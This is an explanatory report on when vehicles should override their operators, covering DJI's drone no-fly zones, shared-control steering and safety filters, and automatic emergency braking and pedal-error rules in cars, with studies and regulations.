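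DJI's unlocking system let pilots cancel the drone's restrictions, but they had to arrange this beforehand. The system resembles a rule Slavkovik and colleagues proposed, that users should not be able to force through a command that endangers bystanders. DJI accepted the pilot's word in less sensitive places, but its staff asked for proof around the most sensitive sites.

Asian Surveying & Mapping reported that DJI staffed the service that reviewed applications around the clock and processed most requests within 30 minutes. Government and public safety agencies that DJI had checked in advance could get long-term certificates covering a whole country.

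### From enforcement to warnings

DJI began to give up enforcement in Europe in January 2024, when it started replacing its own zones with official maps in the UK and nine other countries. It extended the change to the United States on 13 January 2025. Its apps there now display FAA data, and former restricted zones appear as "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot gets an alert but can fly on.

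DJI's main reason for removing no-fly zones was that regulators hold the operator responsible and had never required geofencing. The FAA confirmed to Popular Science that it does not require geofencing. In PetaPixel's *DJI Says Getting Rid of No-Fly Zones Will Aid Emergency Services* (2025), Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, compared drones with light aircraft: "Your Cessna [plane] does not prevent you from flying anywhere."

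DJI also gave practical reasons in a second post, *DJI's GEO System Is An Education - Not Enforcement - Tool*. A pilot could get instant approval to fly in controlled airspace from the FAA's automated system and still have to wait for DJI to unlock the drone. DJI's zones around airports followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map. The company denied that politics had influenced the decision, which came while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese drones.

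Delays caused by geofencing matter most to rescuers. DJI's public safety director, Wayne Baker, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather that left no time to deal with permissions. But DroneXL (2025) reports that DJI had no documented case of such a delay causing a death. The company cited more than 1,000 drone-assisted rescues since 2013, which is evidence that drones are useful to rescuers but doesn't establish how often geofencing delayed them.

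The title of DJI's post is hard to accept as a description of the old system. Even if the company meant to educate pilots, the system could also stop their drones from taking off.

One critic, Brendan Schulman, had been DJI's head of policy and a press contact for the launch of GEO. He said there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety, and he expected the change to matter most among pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. DJI replied in effect that Europe had shown no evidence of increased risk. Neither statement included figures, and DJI had made the change in only some European countries, about a year earlier at most. Incident counts also don't show how many incidents geofencing prevented.

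Less than a week before the US announcement, a DJI drone reportedly hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and put it out of action while the fires were still burning. The FBI said the drone appeared to have violated a temporary flight restriction. Geofences are meant to prevent such collisions, and DJI was still enforcing them in the United States at the time, so the collision is better evidence of gaps in the old system than of the danger of removing it. One gap may have been that a temporary zone protects an aircraft only if the drone's map is updated in time.

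The collision also weakens the argument that identification can replace enforcement. DJI and regulators rely on Remote ID, a signal that drones broadcast like an electronic licence plate. Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas* notes that the drone in Los Angeles reportedly weighed less than 250 grams and might not have been broadcasting Remote ID.

### The rules since 2025

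European rules require geo-awareness, which means a drone's maker must let the pilot load official zone maps and the pilot must keep them up to date. According to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* (2026), a European standard published that year calls for drones to warn the pilot before they breach a zone and treats geofencing as optional. Unmanned Airspace reports that since January 2026, DJI drones with a European class label have relied only on the official national maps. This should remove the map mismatches that prevented some pilots from flying.

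The United States is creating more restricted zones without requiring drones to keep themselves out. On 6 May, the FAA (2026) proposed a rule that would let owners or operators of certain sites apply to restrict drone flights around them. Congress had ordered such a process in 2016, with an original deadline of January 2017, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The FAA expects more than 9,000 applications in five years. A standard restriction would typically cover the site's property up to 400 feet, with exceptions for some approved operators. The agency later extended the comment period beyond 6 July.

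Unmanned Airspace's *FAA publishes proposed rule for protecting critical infrastructure from rogue drones* quotes the proposal's statement that a restriction would not by itself create a physical boundary. If a drone entered, the site could call the police, who could use Remote ID to find the pilot. The U.S. Department of Transportation lists fines, loss of a licence and criminal charges among the possible penalties.

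Authorities already enforce temporary no-fly zones by seizing drones and arresting people who fly them. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that a 26-year-old Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston faces charges. A drone that enforced an up-to-date map of these zones could have refused to take off, which would have avoided the charges and the police work.

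### Should the maker or the operator enforce a public rule?

The best argument for leaving enforcement to the operator is that permission depends on facts the manufacturer may not have. A police pilot and a tourist can stand in the same place with the same drone, and only the police pilot may be allowed to fly. If the manufacturer decides, a private company becomes a second licensing authority, and its mistakes can ground people who are obeying the law. Competitors may also sell drones without the restriction, which would leave the public only partly protected.

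Welsh's Cessna comparison is less convincing. A Cessna pilot has extensive training, while many drone operators, according to the FAA's proposal, have no aviation knowledge or experience. A false override is also less dangerous on a drone. A Cessna that refused to cross a boundary could put the people inside it at risk, whereas a drone can usually hover while its pilot sorts out the problem. *F* in the threshold rule is therefore small for most drone flights, although it can be large during a rescue.

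Penalties alone work poorly on people who don't know they are breaking a rule. They also come after the flight, when the drone may already have hit a firefighting aircraft and damaged its wing. But a geofence should not be the only protection either, because it depends on a current map and an accurate position fix.

Regulators could write the rule and supply the map, and manufacturers could make drones enforce it unless the pilot has official permission. DJI complained that pilots with instant FAA approval still had to wait for the company. If the drone accepted that approval directly, most of the delay would disappear, and rescue services could hold standing permission. The system would need secure approvals, and it would have to work offline and apply to every manufacturer. DJI has already removed one of the main objections to enforcement, the mismatch between its own zones and the law,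 by switching to official maps.

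## Shared control: combining the operator's command with the vehicle's own

In shared control, the operator and the vehicle's computer both control the vehicle's motion at the same time, whereas a geofence intervenes only when a drone nears a boundary. For example, when a driver's command would turn a car's front wheels 10°, the computer may reduce the angle to 8°. Overrides therefore vary in degree, and the operator may not notice them.

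Engineers usually combine the operator's and the vehicle's commands in one of three ways: they average the two, connect the person and a motor to the same wheel or stick, or change the person's command only when it would be unsafe. All three work well while the person and the computer agree, but they behave differently when the two disagree, for example about which way to steer around an obstacle in the middle of the road.

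### Averaging the two commands

Blending takes a weighted average of the operator's command and the machine's:

*u* = (1 − *λ*)*u*<sub>human</sub> + *λu*<sub>machine</sub>

The weight *λ* is the machine's share of the control. At 0 the operator drives alone, and at 1 the vehicle drives itself.

Suppose a barrel stands in the road, and the car must steer at least 6° to either side to miss it. The driver steers 10° left and the computer commands 10° right, either of which would be safe by itself. With equal weights the average is zero, and the car drives straight into the barrel. If the computer's command has weight *λ* and the driver's has weight 1 − *λ*, the car steers 10(1 − 2*λ*) degrees to the left, so it hits the barrel whenever *λ* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

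Designers can reduce this risk by raising *λ* when the driver's command looks dangerous. As *λ* approaches 1, the car follows the computer's path instead of a route between the computer's and the driver's. But the driver then loses control of the steering just when he is trying hardest to steer, so the system has in effect taken over.

### When the machine has missed the obstacle

Raising *λ* also assumes that the computer has detected the obstacle. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2017) simulated a case in which the computer had missed it. The car travelled at 20 metres per second and had steer-by-wire, so no mechanical link joined the steering wheel to the front wheels. This lets a computer blend the commands without the driver feeling anything through the steering wheel.

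The simulated driver steered around the obstacle while the automation kept steering back towards the original path. The more weight the automation had, the less the car moved aside and the harder the driver had to steer. Under the formula, if the machine commands straight ahead, a driver who needs 10° of steering has to command 10/(1 − *λ*) degrees, which is 14° when *λ* is 0.3 and 33° when it is 0.7. If the machine steers back, the driver has to command even more.

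This is worse than a missed override, because the automation opposed a command that would have prevented the crash. Yet on a clear road, the same large weight helped the car follow its path more accurately with less effort from the driver. No fixed weight suits both situations, so Li and colleagues had the software adjust it:

1. The software predicts how the driver would steer if he and the automation were following the same path.
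2. It averages the difference between that prediction and the driver's actual steering over the last second.
3. If the average reaches 0.1 radians (about 6° at the steering wheel), it raises the driver's weight from 0.3 to 0.7.

The change helped, but the software took a second to detect that the driver had a different plan, and the car covers 20 metres in that time. With a lower threshold, the software would react sooner but would also respond to ordinary variations in steering. The sudden change of weight also made the driver's steering input drop abruptly.

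Li and colleagues simulated the driver with equations instead of testing real people, and they assumed that he had learned exactly how the automation would respond. A second simulated driver, who steered as if in an ordinary car, made less effort to compensate and avoided the obstacle less well. Real drivers who have just bought a car may be more like the second one.

### Blending goals

Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, combine the person's wishes with the machine's at an earlier stage. They argue that systems which blend motor commands become unresponsive in cluttered places, because they give little weight to commands that look unsafe, and near obstacles many do. Their software, which they tested on a simulated powered wheelchair, blends the two sides' choice of where to go next:

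1. It converts the joystick's movements into a point two metres away, in the direction the user has been steering.
2. If the point is in or near an obstacle, the software moves it to a safer place. The direction of the shift combines a push away from the obstacle with the recent movement of the user's point, and the push has slightly more weight.
3. A path planner drives the wheelchair towards the adjusted point and around anything in between.

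This is a form of rerouting on a very small scale. Every command from the user changes the wheelchair's goal, but only the planner controls the motors.

Twenty students drove the wheelchair through two doorways, once with goal blending and once with an established system that blends commands. Half used goal blending first. The students had to follow a line of red dots on the floor as closely as they could. The software had no information about the line, so the distance between the line and the wheelchair's path measured how well each system let people go where they wanted.

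At an open doorway the systems performed about equally well. At the other doorway, two pedestrians stood near the door and the line turned sharply just in front of it. The command-blending system effectively discarded the turn as unsafe, and almost everyone failed to get through on the first attempt. Students had to reverse an average of 2.29 times with that system and 0.12 times with goal blending. With goal blending they also stayed closer to the line, finished sooner and spent less of the time steering. Jiang and colleagues report no collisions with goal blending.

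The few students who reversed with goal blending had all used the other system first. They said they intervened early because they expected the wheelchair to fail again, so their distrust of the first system evidently carried over to the second.

The difference at the cluttered doorway is large, but Jiang and colleagues compared their method with only one other method, which was especially cautious near obstacles. Many people who need a powered wheelchair have less control of their hands than these students, so it may be harder to infer a goal from their joystick movements. For use in cars, the software would also have to allow for traffic rules, pedals and turn signals. A goal two metres ahead is useful only at low speed, since a car at 20 metres per second reaches it in a tenth of a second.

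### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel or stick while the operator holds it. ("Haptic" means relating to touch.) The sum of two torques determines how it moves:

*T* = *T*<sub>human</sub> + *T*<sub>machine</sub>

A simple design makes the motor act like a spring that pulls the wheel from its present angle *θ* towards the angle the computer has calculated:

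*T*<sub>machine</sub> = *k*(*θ*<sub>machine</sub> − *θ*)

If the stiffness *k* is 0.2 newton metres per degree, a driver who holds the wheel 10° away from the computer's angle has to resist 2 newton metres of torque.

This does not remove the problem with the barrel. If the driver pulls left and the motor pulls equally hard to the right, the wheel stays straight. But the driver can feel the opposing force, and can then either give way or pull harder. Li and colleagues point out that drivers can resist the motor by tensing their muscles, so they can override it as long as its torque stays below what a person can withstand. Boeing's soft limits also push back against the pilot, but only near the edge of the flight envelope. In both cases the pilot or driver can override the system by using more force, without having to look for a switch.

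Haptic control typically fails when the driver and the computer steer against each other. The driver has to keep pushing against the steering motor for as long as the computer is wrong, but can also overpower the motor when the computer is right.

Experiments with shared control of steering wheels have found modest benefits. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on touch signals in automated cars, cites a 2011 study by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds before contact. The hit rate was 21.2% with manual steering and 15.2% with haptic shared control, so the motor prevented roughly three hits in ten. It also cites a 2010 study by Tsoi and colleagues of a system meant to keep drivers in lane. Drivers who began a lane change met extra torque at first, but overall they kept to the lane better and said they felt comfortable and in control.

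Traded control avoids the struggle by giving all the authority to one side at a time. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automation gives up the steering when the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and resumes once the torque has stayed below that level for more than a second. With the spring described above, a driver would reach that threshold by holding the wheel just 1° from the computer's angle. The driver can therefore cancel a bad manoeuvre easily, but could also cancel a good one by accident.

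### Passing on the nearest safe command

A safety filter has no steering plan of its own to average with the driver's. At each moment it chooses the command *u* that

minimises |*u* − *u*<sub>human</sub>|², provided that *u* keeps the vehicle safe.

If the operator's command is already safe, the nearest safe command is the operator's own, and the filter changes nothing.

To apply this rule, engineers need a measure of safety that the computer can calculate. Take a car that is driving towards an obstacle at distance *d* with speed *v*, and whose brakes can slow it by at most *b*. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, so the distance it has to spare is

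*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*).

While *h* is zero or more, the car can still stop in time. A filter could wait until *h* reached zero, but it would then have to brake as hard as possible. To make the braking gradual, engineers limit how fast the spare distance may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*.

If *α* is 0.5 per second, the spare distance may shrink no faster than half its current value per second. A function used this way is called a control barrier function.

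The distance *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and the speed changes at the rate *a*, which is the car's acceleration. So

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/*b*.

Putting this into the limit gives −*v* − *va*/*b* ≥ −*αh*, and solving for *a* gives

*a* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1).

The filter sends the car either the driver's acceleration or this upper limit, whichever is lower. For a car moving at 10 metres per second, with *b* at 5 metres per second squared and *α* at 0.5, a driver who commands +1 gets the following:

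| Distance to the obstacle | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration the car receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 30 m | +2.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

Each row assumes the car is still moving at 10 metres per second. If the filter has been working since the car was further away, the car will already have slowed down. For a driver who commands +1 throughout, the filter starts to act at 34 metres, and its braking peaks at only about 2.5 metres per second squared.

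When the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car needs only half that distance to stop. The driver could safely coast for another second, but the filter brakes anyway. Strictly speaking, this is a false override, although a mild one. A larger *α* makes the filter brake later and harder. If *α* is 2, it does not override a coasting driver until the obstacle is 15 metres away.

Early braking also leaves a margin for error in the model. Suppose a wet road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, but the software still uses 5. A filter that brakes fully only when the obstacle is 10 metres away will hit it at about 6 metres per second. The gradual filter never needs more than about 2.5, so it stops the car in time. On ice, where the limit is perhaps 1, neither filter would stop the car in time.

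A filter that misses an obstacle does not help the driver avoid it, but it also has no preferred path to pull the driver back to. A driver who sees the obstacle can swerve freely, unless the swerve would cross another boundary the filter enforces, such as the edge of the lane.

A filter's typical weakness is that the nearest safe command can be a bad one. At the barrel, safe steering is at least 6° to the left or at least 6° to the right. A driver steering 1° left gets 6° left, but if his hand moves to 1° right, the filter jumps to 6° right. If the filter can also brake, it may stop the vehicle in front of the barrel and keep it there. Mathematicians call a set of options with a gap like this non-convex. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) is an attempt to build a filter that can handle such sets.

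### MIT's co-pilot

One solution is to choose which side of an obstacle to pass before calculating the command. Sterling Anderson, Karl Iagnemma and colleagues at MIT developed a constraint-based co-pilot for ground vehicles that works out where the vehicle can safely go and how hard it would have to manoeuvre to stay there. Li and colleagues list it among systems that leave the driver in control most of the time and act only when they calculate that the vehicle is at risk.

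The co-pilot combines features of blending and filtering. Jiang and colleagues group it with systems that blend commands using a changing weight. In such a system, the weight *λ* can stay near zero while an easy escape remains, then rise as the escape gets harder. Like a filter, the co-pilot protects a region and doesn't need a single path the driver must follow.

A later version used homotopies, which are groups of paths that can be bent into each other without crossing an obstacle. All the paths that pass the barrel on the left form one group, and those that pass on the right form another. If the software plans within one group at a time, it will not steer between the two.

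MIT's news office reported in 2012 that the team had run more than 1,200 trials with few collisions, most of which occurred when the vehicle's camera failed to identify an obstacle. The co-pilot therefore depends on detection as much as the automation in the 2017 simulation does. But if the co-pilot detected no danger, it would probably leave the steering to the driver, who could still avoid an obstacle he had seen.

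### Early corrections and late ones

Oh, Lidard and colleagues put the choice between gradual and last-moment filters to 83 people in a racing simulator. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, could not write down a formula like the one for the braking car, because the game's physics were hidden from them and the software had to consider 133 numbers at once. They trained a neural network instead, through more than three weeks of simulated driving. It estimates how safe the car's state is, *V*, and how safe it would remain after a given command, *Q*. The gradual filter then picks the command nearest to the driver's for which

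*Q* ≥ *γV*,

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how much safety the car may lose in one step. It does the same job as 1 − *α* would if time advanced in steps. The last-moment filter used the same network but waited until the estimated safety reached zero. It then ignored the driver's input and applied what the network rated as the safest command.

The participants drove a BMW race car around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda to overtake. They drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with one of the filters or none, then five minutes without help again. Each filter group had 29 people, and the unassisted group had 25. Oh and colleagues told everyone that they might get help in the middle session, so expecting help could not explain the differences between groups.

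| | Gradual filter | Last-moment filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of driving time with a correction | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average size of the change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

The gradual filter acted more often but changed less. Its drivers felt significantly more in control than those with the last-moment filter, and they rated the drive as smoother and more satisfying. The gradual-filter drivers' sense of control did not differ significantly from that of people driving without help. Drivers with the last-moment filter also found the assistant less predictable than drivers without one did.

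Drivers with the gradual filter left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had fewer failures overall, but the fall in collisions was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues suggest that unassisted drivers often spun off the track before they could hit anyone. They had also trained the network with opponents that were not trying to cause a crash, because a filter that guarded against deliberate side-swipes would never let anyone overtake. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, so the reason to prefer the gradual one is how it felt to drive.

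The preference for early, small corrections seems to contradict the experience with Auto GCAS, whose designers waited until the last moment to keep pilots' trust, but the difference is probably due to how often the systems act. A fighter pilot may never experience a fly-up outside training, so a violent recovery is acceptable if it comes only when needed. A racing driver is at the limit for much of every lap, and the last-moment filter took over for nearly a fifth of the session. When a system has to act that often, the size of each correction matters more to the operator than how many there are.

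Oh and colleagues warn that drivers might come to rely on the filter and fail to learn the skill. The simulator did not move, so nobody felt the sudden braking. The participants were university volunteers, most of whom had never raced. Tests of shared control often use similar volunteers. Of the 66 participants in the 2025 study on non-convex constraints, 91% were under 35, and most were students or engineers. This evidence therefore covers few older drivers, who may react more slowly or grip the wheel differently.

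### Asking what the operator wants

Every method so far has to infer the operator's plan from the movement of a wheel, pedal or joystick. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (Avraham and Mirsky, 2024) lets the controller ask instead. The operator in its tests is a "black box", meaning the controller can't see how it makes decisions. Both operator and controller were computer programs, so the results concern when a machine should ask, not how people would answer.

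In one test, the operator of a simulated lunar lander chose which engine to fire, but the engine fired only if the controller supplied fuel, so the controller could block any command. A controller that learned without asking for advice had a failure rate of 34.3%. Another, which asked for advice whenever it was less than 95% confident in its choice, about 20 times in 200 steps, had a failure rate of 23.9%. However, results varied so much between runs that the benefit is uncertain, and the lander's overall score was no better with advice (208) than without it (212).

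A controller's choice of adviser can matter more than how often it asks for advice. Avraham and Mirsky compared a "teacher", who knows the whole system, with an "expert", who knows only what would be best for the operator's own part at the next step. They built a small puzzle in which the controller had to accept one failure to succeed later. Without advice, it failed nearly half the time. When it asked for advice at every step, it failed 1% of the time with the teacher and 99% of the time with the expert.

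A driver is usually closer to the expert. He knows which way he wants to turn but may not know what the computer has planned or how it will respond. Asking him which way he wants to go does not tell the car what it should do. A driver who is about to hit a barrel also has no time to answer. Questions seem more suitable for slow vehicles, or for learning a person's habits before an emergency.

### Horse and rider

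Frank Flemisch, an aerospace engineer, proposed a horse and its rider as a model for dividing control. He developed the idea with colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center in the early 2000s, while working on ways to make flying as easy as driving a car. The rider decides where to go, and the horse chooses its footing and avoids trees without being told. The reins and the saddle let each feel what the other is doing.

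The rider can also direct the horse closely with a tight rein or let it follow the path by itself with a loose one. Similarly, a vehicle's operator should be able to move gradually between close control and light supervision, and always feel which is in effect. Haptic shared control suits this well because the wheel carries signals in both directions, but blending through steer-by-wire is a poor fit unless designers add another way for the operator to feel the machine's contribution.

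The comparison also suggests that the leader may differ between parts of the task. In *Joint Decision Making and Cooperative Driver-Vehicle Interaction during Critical Driving Situations*, which Flemisch co-wrote, Altendorf, Weßel and colleagues (2016) separate the steering and speed control of a car from the choice of manoeuvre and the choice of route. A driver might decide to overtake and let the car carry out the lane change. They also want the driver and the car each to be able to do the whole driving task. Otherwise the driver is left with whatever the designers could not automate, and the two together can perform worse than before.

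They propose resolving conflicts through arbitration, which they describe as "more like a fast negotiation" than a switch. For example, the vehicle might suggest an evasive manoeuvre through the wheel, then strengthen or drop the suggestion depending on how the driver responds. This is appealing when there are several seconds to spare, but the drivers in Mulder and Abbink's experiment had 1.4 seconds, and the software in the 2017 simulation needed one second just to detect that the driver disagreed.

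A horse and rider also spend months or years learning each other's signals, while a person may collect a rental car and drive it onto a motorway ten minutes later. Riders do get hurt when a horse bolts or refuses a jump. The comparison is useful for deciding how a vehicle should behave while there is time to settle a disagreement, but not for deciding who should prevail when time runs out. Carmakers have had to make that second decision for the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars.

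## Cars that brake, steer or cut power against the driver

Automatic emergency braking is probably the most widespread override system in any vehicle. It applies the brakes when a driver is about to hit something and has not reacted. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to fit it to nearly all their US cars by 2022, and by the end of 2023 at least 95% of their vehicles had it, according to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Many drivers first learn how the system behaves when it brakes for them, unlike F-16 pilots, who practise with their aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS.

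### From detection to braking

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a 2023 proposal from the US road safety regulator, describes a system whose sensors detect that a crash is imminent and which applies the brakes if the driver has not. A typical system works like this:

1. A camera, a radar or both detect objects ahead. Software separates cars and pedestrians from things the car can ignore, such as an overhead sign.
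2. The software estimates how far away each object is, how fast the car is closing on it, and whether their paths will cross.
3. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. A car 30 metres from an obstacle and closing at 15 metres per second has two seconds.
4. When the time to collision falls below one threshold, the car warns the driver. Below a second threshold, it brakes.
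5. It releases the brakes when the danger has passed or the driver cancels.

The hardest choice is the second threshold. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing by *v* gives the shortest time to collision at which braking can still prevent the crash:

*t*<sub>brake</sub> = *v* / (2*a*).

The driver may also be able to steer round the obstacle. Moving sideways by a distance *w* with a sideways acceleration *s* takes

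*t*<sub>steer</sub> = √(2*w* / *s*),

whatever the car's speed. Suppose the car can brake at 9 metres per second squared, and the driver needs to move 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared. The driver can then swerve until about 0.9 seconds before the collision.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 km/h | 7 m | 0.6 s | 0.9 s |
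| 60 km/h | 15 m | 0.9 s | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 1.5 s | 0.9 s |

At 40 km/h, the car can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear, then brake and still stop in time. A driver who was going to swerve would already have done so, so false overrides should be rare. Above about 58 km/h, waiting that long leaves too little room to stop. At 100 km/h, a car that waits until 0.9 seconds before the collision will hit the obstacle at about 65 km/h. To stop in time, it has to brake while an alert driver might still be about to change lanes. The designers of Auto GCAS found a trigger point late enough to avoid interfering with pilots and early enough to save the aircraft, but there may be no such point for a car at motorway speeds.

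Drivers can usually cancel automatic emergency braking in several ways. UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in cars and vans, requires that drivers be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking by any positive action that shows they are aware of the emergency. Examples include operating the indicator or pressing the accelerator far enough to make an automatic gearbox change down (kick-down). Many cars also stop braking if the driver turns the wheel sharply. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds the missing force instead of cancelling.

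The steering wheel and pedals are convenient controls for cancelling an automatic intervention because the driver's hands and feet are already on them. But a frightened driver may jerk the wheel or stamp on a pedal without having decided to cancel the intervention.

### When the car ignores the accelerator

A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake feels the car speed up and may press harder. Flooring the accelerator cancels some emergency braking systems, so they will not stop the car. Pedal-error control treats the same input as a mistake. It typically acts when the car is stationary or moving slowly, an obstacle is within a few metres, and the driver presses the accelerator much further or faster than parking requires. The car then cuts power, which this report classes as refusing the command to accelerate, and some models also brake.

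UN Regulation 175, in force since June 2025, sets a test for these systems. The car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would have without the system.

A car that accelerates at 4 metres per second squared reaches about 10 km/h after 1 metre and 12.5 km/h after 1.5 metres. To pass the test, it would have to hit the obstacle at no more than about 7 km/h in the first case and 8 km/h in the second. Slowing the car this much is more certain to prevent a broken shop window than an injury to a pedestrian's leg. The benefit is larger if the car would otherwise have kept accelerating at the same rate, because it would be travelling at 32 km/h after 10 metres.

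Japan will require the equipment on new domestic models of passenger cars with automatic transmission from September 2028, and on new imported models a year later. The country has many elderly drivers, and pedal errors became a national issue in April 2019, when an 87-year-old man drove into a crossing in the Ikebukuro district of Tokyo and killed a woman and her three-year-old daughter. A court found that he had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. However, his car was already moving, so a system designed only to pass the tests in Regulation 175 would probably not have stopped it.

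Toyota introduced an option in Japan in 2020 to cover more of these cases. It suppresses sudden acceleration even when nothing is in front of the car, unless something suggests that the driver intends it, such as an indicator in use or an uphill road. Without an obstacle to detect, the software relies on the driver's behaviour alone, which makes a false override more likely.

The threshold rule favours acting early in a car park, because a false override there usually delays the driver by a few seconds, while a missed one can kill somebody. However, Japanese railways tell drivers trapped at a level crossing to push through the barrier, and a car that refused to drive into an obstacle would leave them on the tracks. A pedal-error system needs to give these drivers a way to override it, such as lifting their foot and pressing again.

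### Speed assistance that gives way

Speed assistance can also cut power, but the driver can always override it. It has been mandatory in every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024. The car reads the speed limit from road signs, a map or both, and reacts when the driver exceeds it. Carmakers can choose among a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, and an automatic reduction in engine power. The first two are only warnings. The fourth limits the driver's command, but the driver can still exceed the speed limit by pressing harder on the pedal.

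The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires intelligent speed assistance to let drivers exceed the speed it prompts. Drivers can also switch the system off, although it comes back on the next time they start the car. This caution is reasonable because the system can get the speed limit wrong. Its camera can mistake a slip road's sign for the motorway's, and its map may not include last week's roadworks. A car held to a wrongly read limit of 50 km/h on a motorway would endanger everyone behind it.

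### The rules for emergency braking

UN Regulation 152 requires much less of emergency braking than the proposed American standard. In its tests, a car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h. A car travelling at 60 km/h may still hit the vehicle at 35 km/h, by which point braking has removed about two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy. The car must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it starts emergency braking if it can anticipate the collision that early. The EU has required all new cars to have emergency braking for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

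The American rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) sets out its main requirements. A car must avoid contact with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, though it does not have to avoid the crash at those speeds. Unlike Regulation 152, the standard bars carmakers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles.

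Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. The amended rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one of the pedestrian tests, but NHTSA denied the other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, sued in January 2025. The court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

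On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* adds that small manufacturers would have until September 2032 and that the proposal includes checks that the system can detect its own malfunctions. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final rule, although some headlines suggest that the extension is settled, including that of NHTSA's own press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

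NHTSA says it proposed the two-year delay because automatic emergency braking has improved more slowly than it expected. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light in the agency's preliminary tests. In Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), a safety group calls the delay unnecessary, and especially odd from a department that is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

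The trade group's president, John Bozzella, argues that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake unpredictably and erratically. The swerving calculation gives his argument some support. A car that must stop from 100 km/h has to brake about 0.6 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer clear, so it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to steer. But the calculation doesn't show how often this would happen, and the trade group has an interest in a weaker rule. Better prediction could also help cars avoid unnecessary braking, for example by recognising from a driver's glance at the mirror that a lane change is coming.

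NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million. That is slightly under $1 million per life saved, even without counting the injuries prevented. Because nearly all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, most of the benefit must come from improving how it works at high speed and in the dark.

### Crashes prevented and false braking

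The evidence from ordinary use is much better for emergency braking than for any of the aircraft systems, because people have driven millions of similar cars with and without it. The largest American analysis comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with NHTSA. In 2025 it reported that emergency braking cut crashes in which a car hit the back of another by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. Pedestrian braking reduced the frontal crashes it targets by only 9%. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but no benefit on unlit roads at night. Both findings fit NHTSA's test results. Most American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

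These figures cover crashes in which the equipped car hits something, but not those in which it brakes for nothing and another car hits it from behind. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused some of them to brake falsely. In 2024 NHTSA widened an investigation of false braking to about 3 million Hondas after owners reported dozens of crashes and injuries. Drivers of other cars have complained about "phantom braking" while the car was controlling its own speed, which is a different fault from overriding a driver who is using the pedals.

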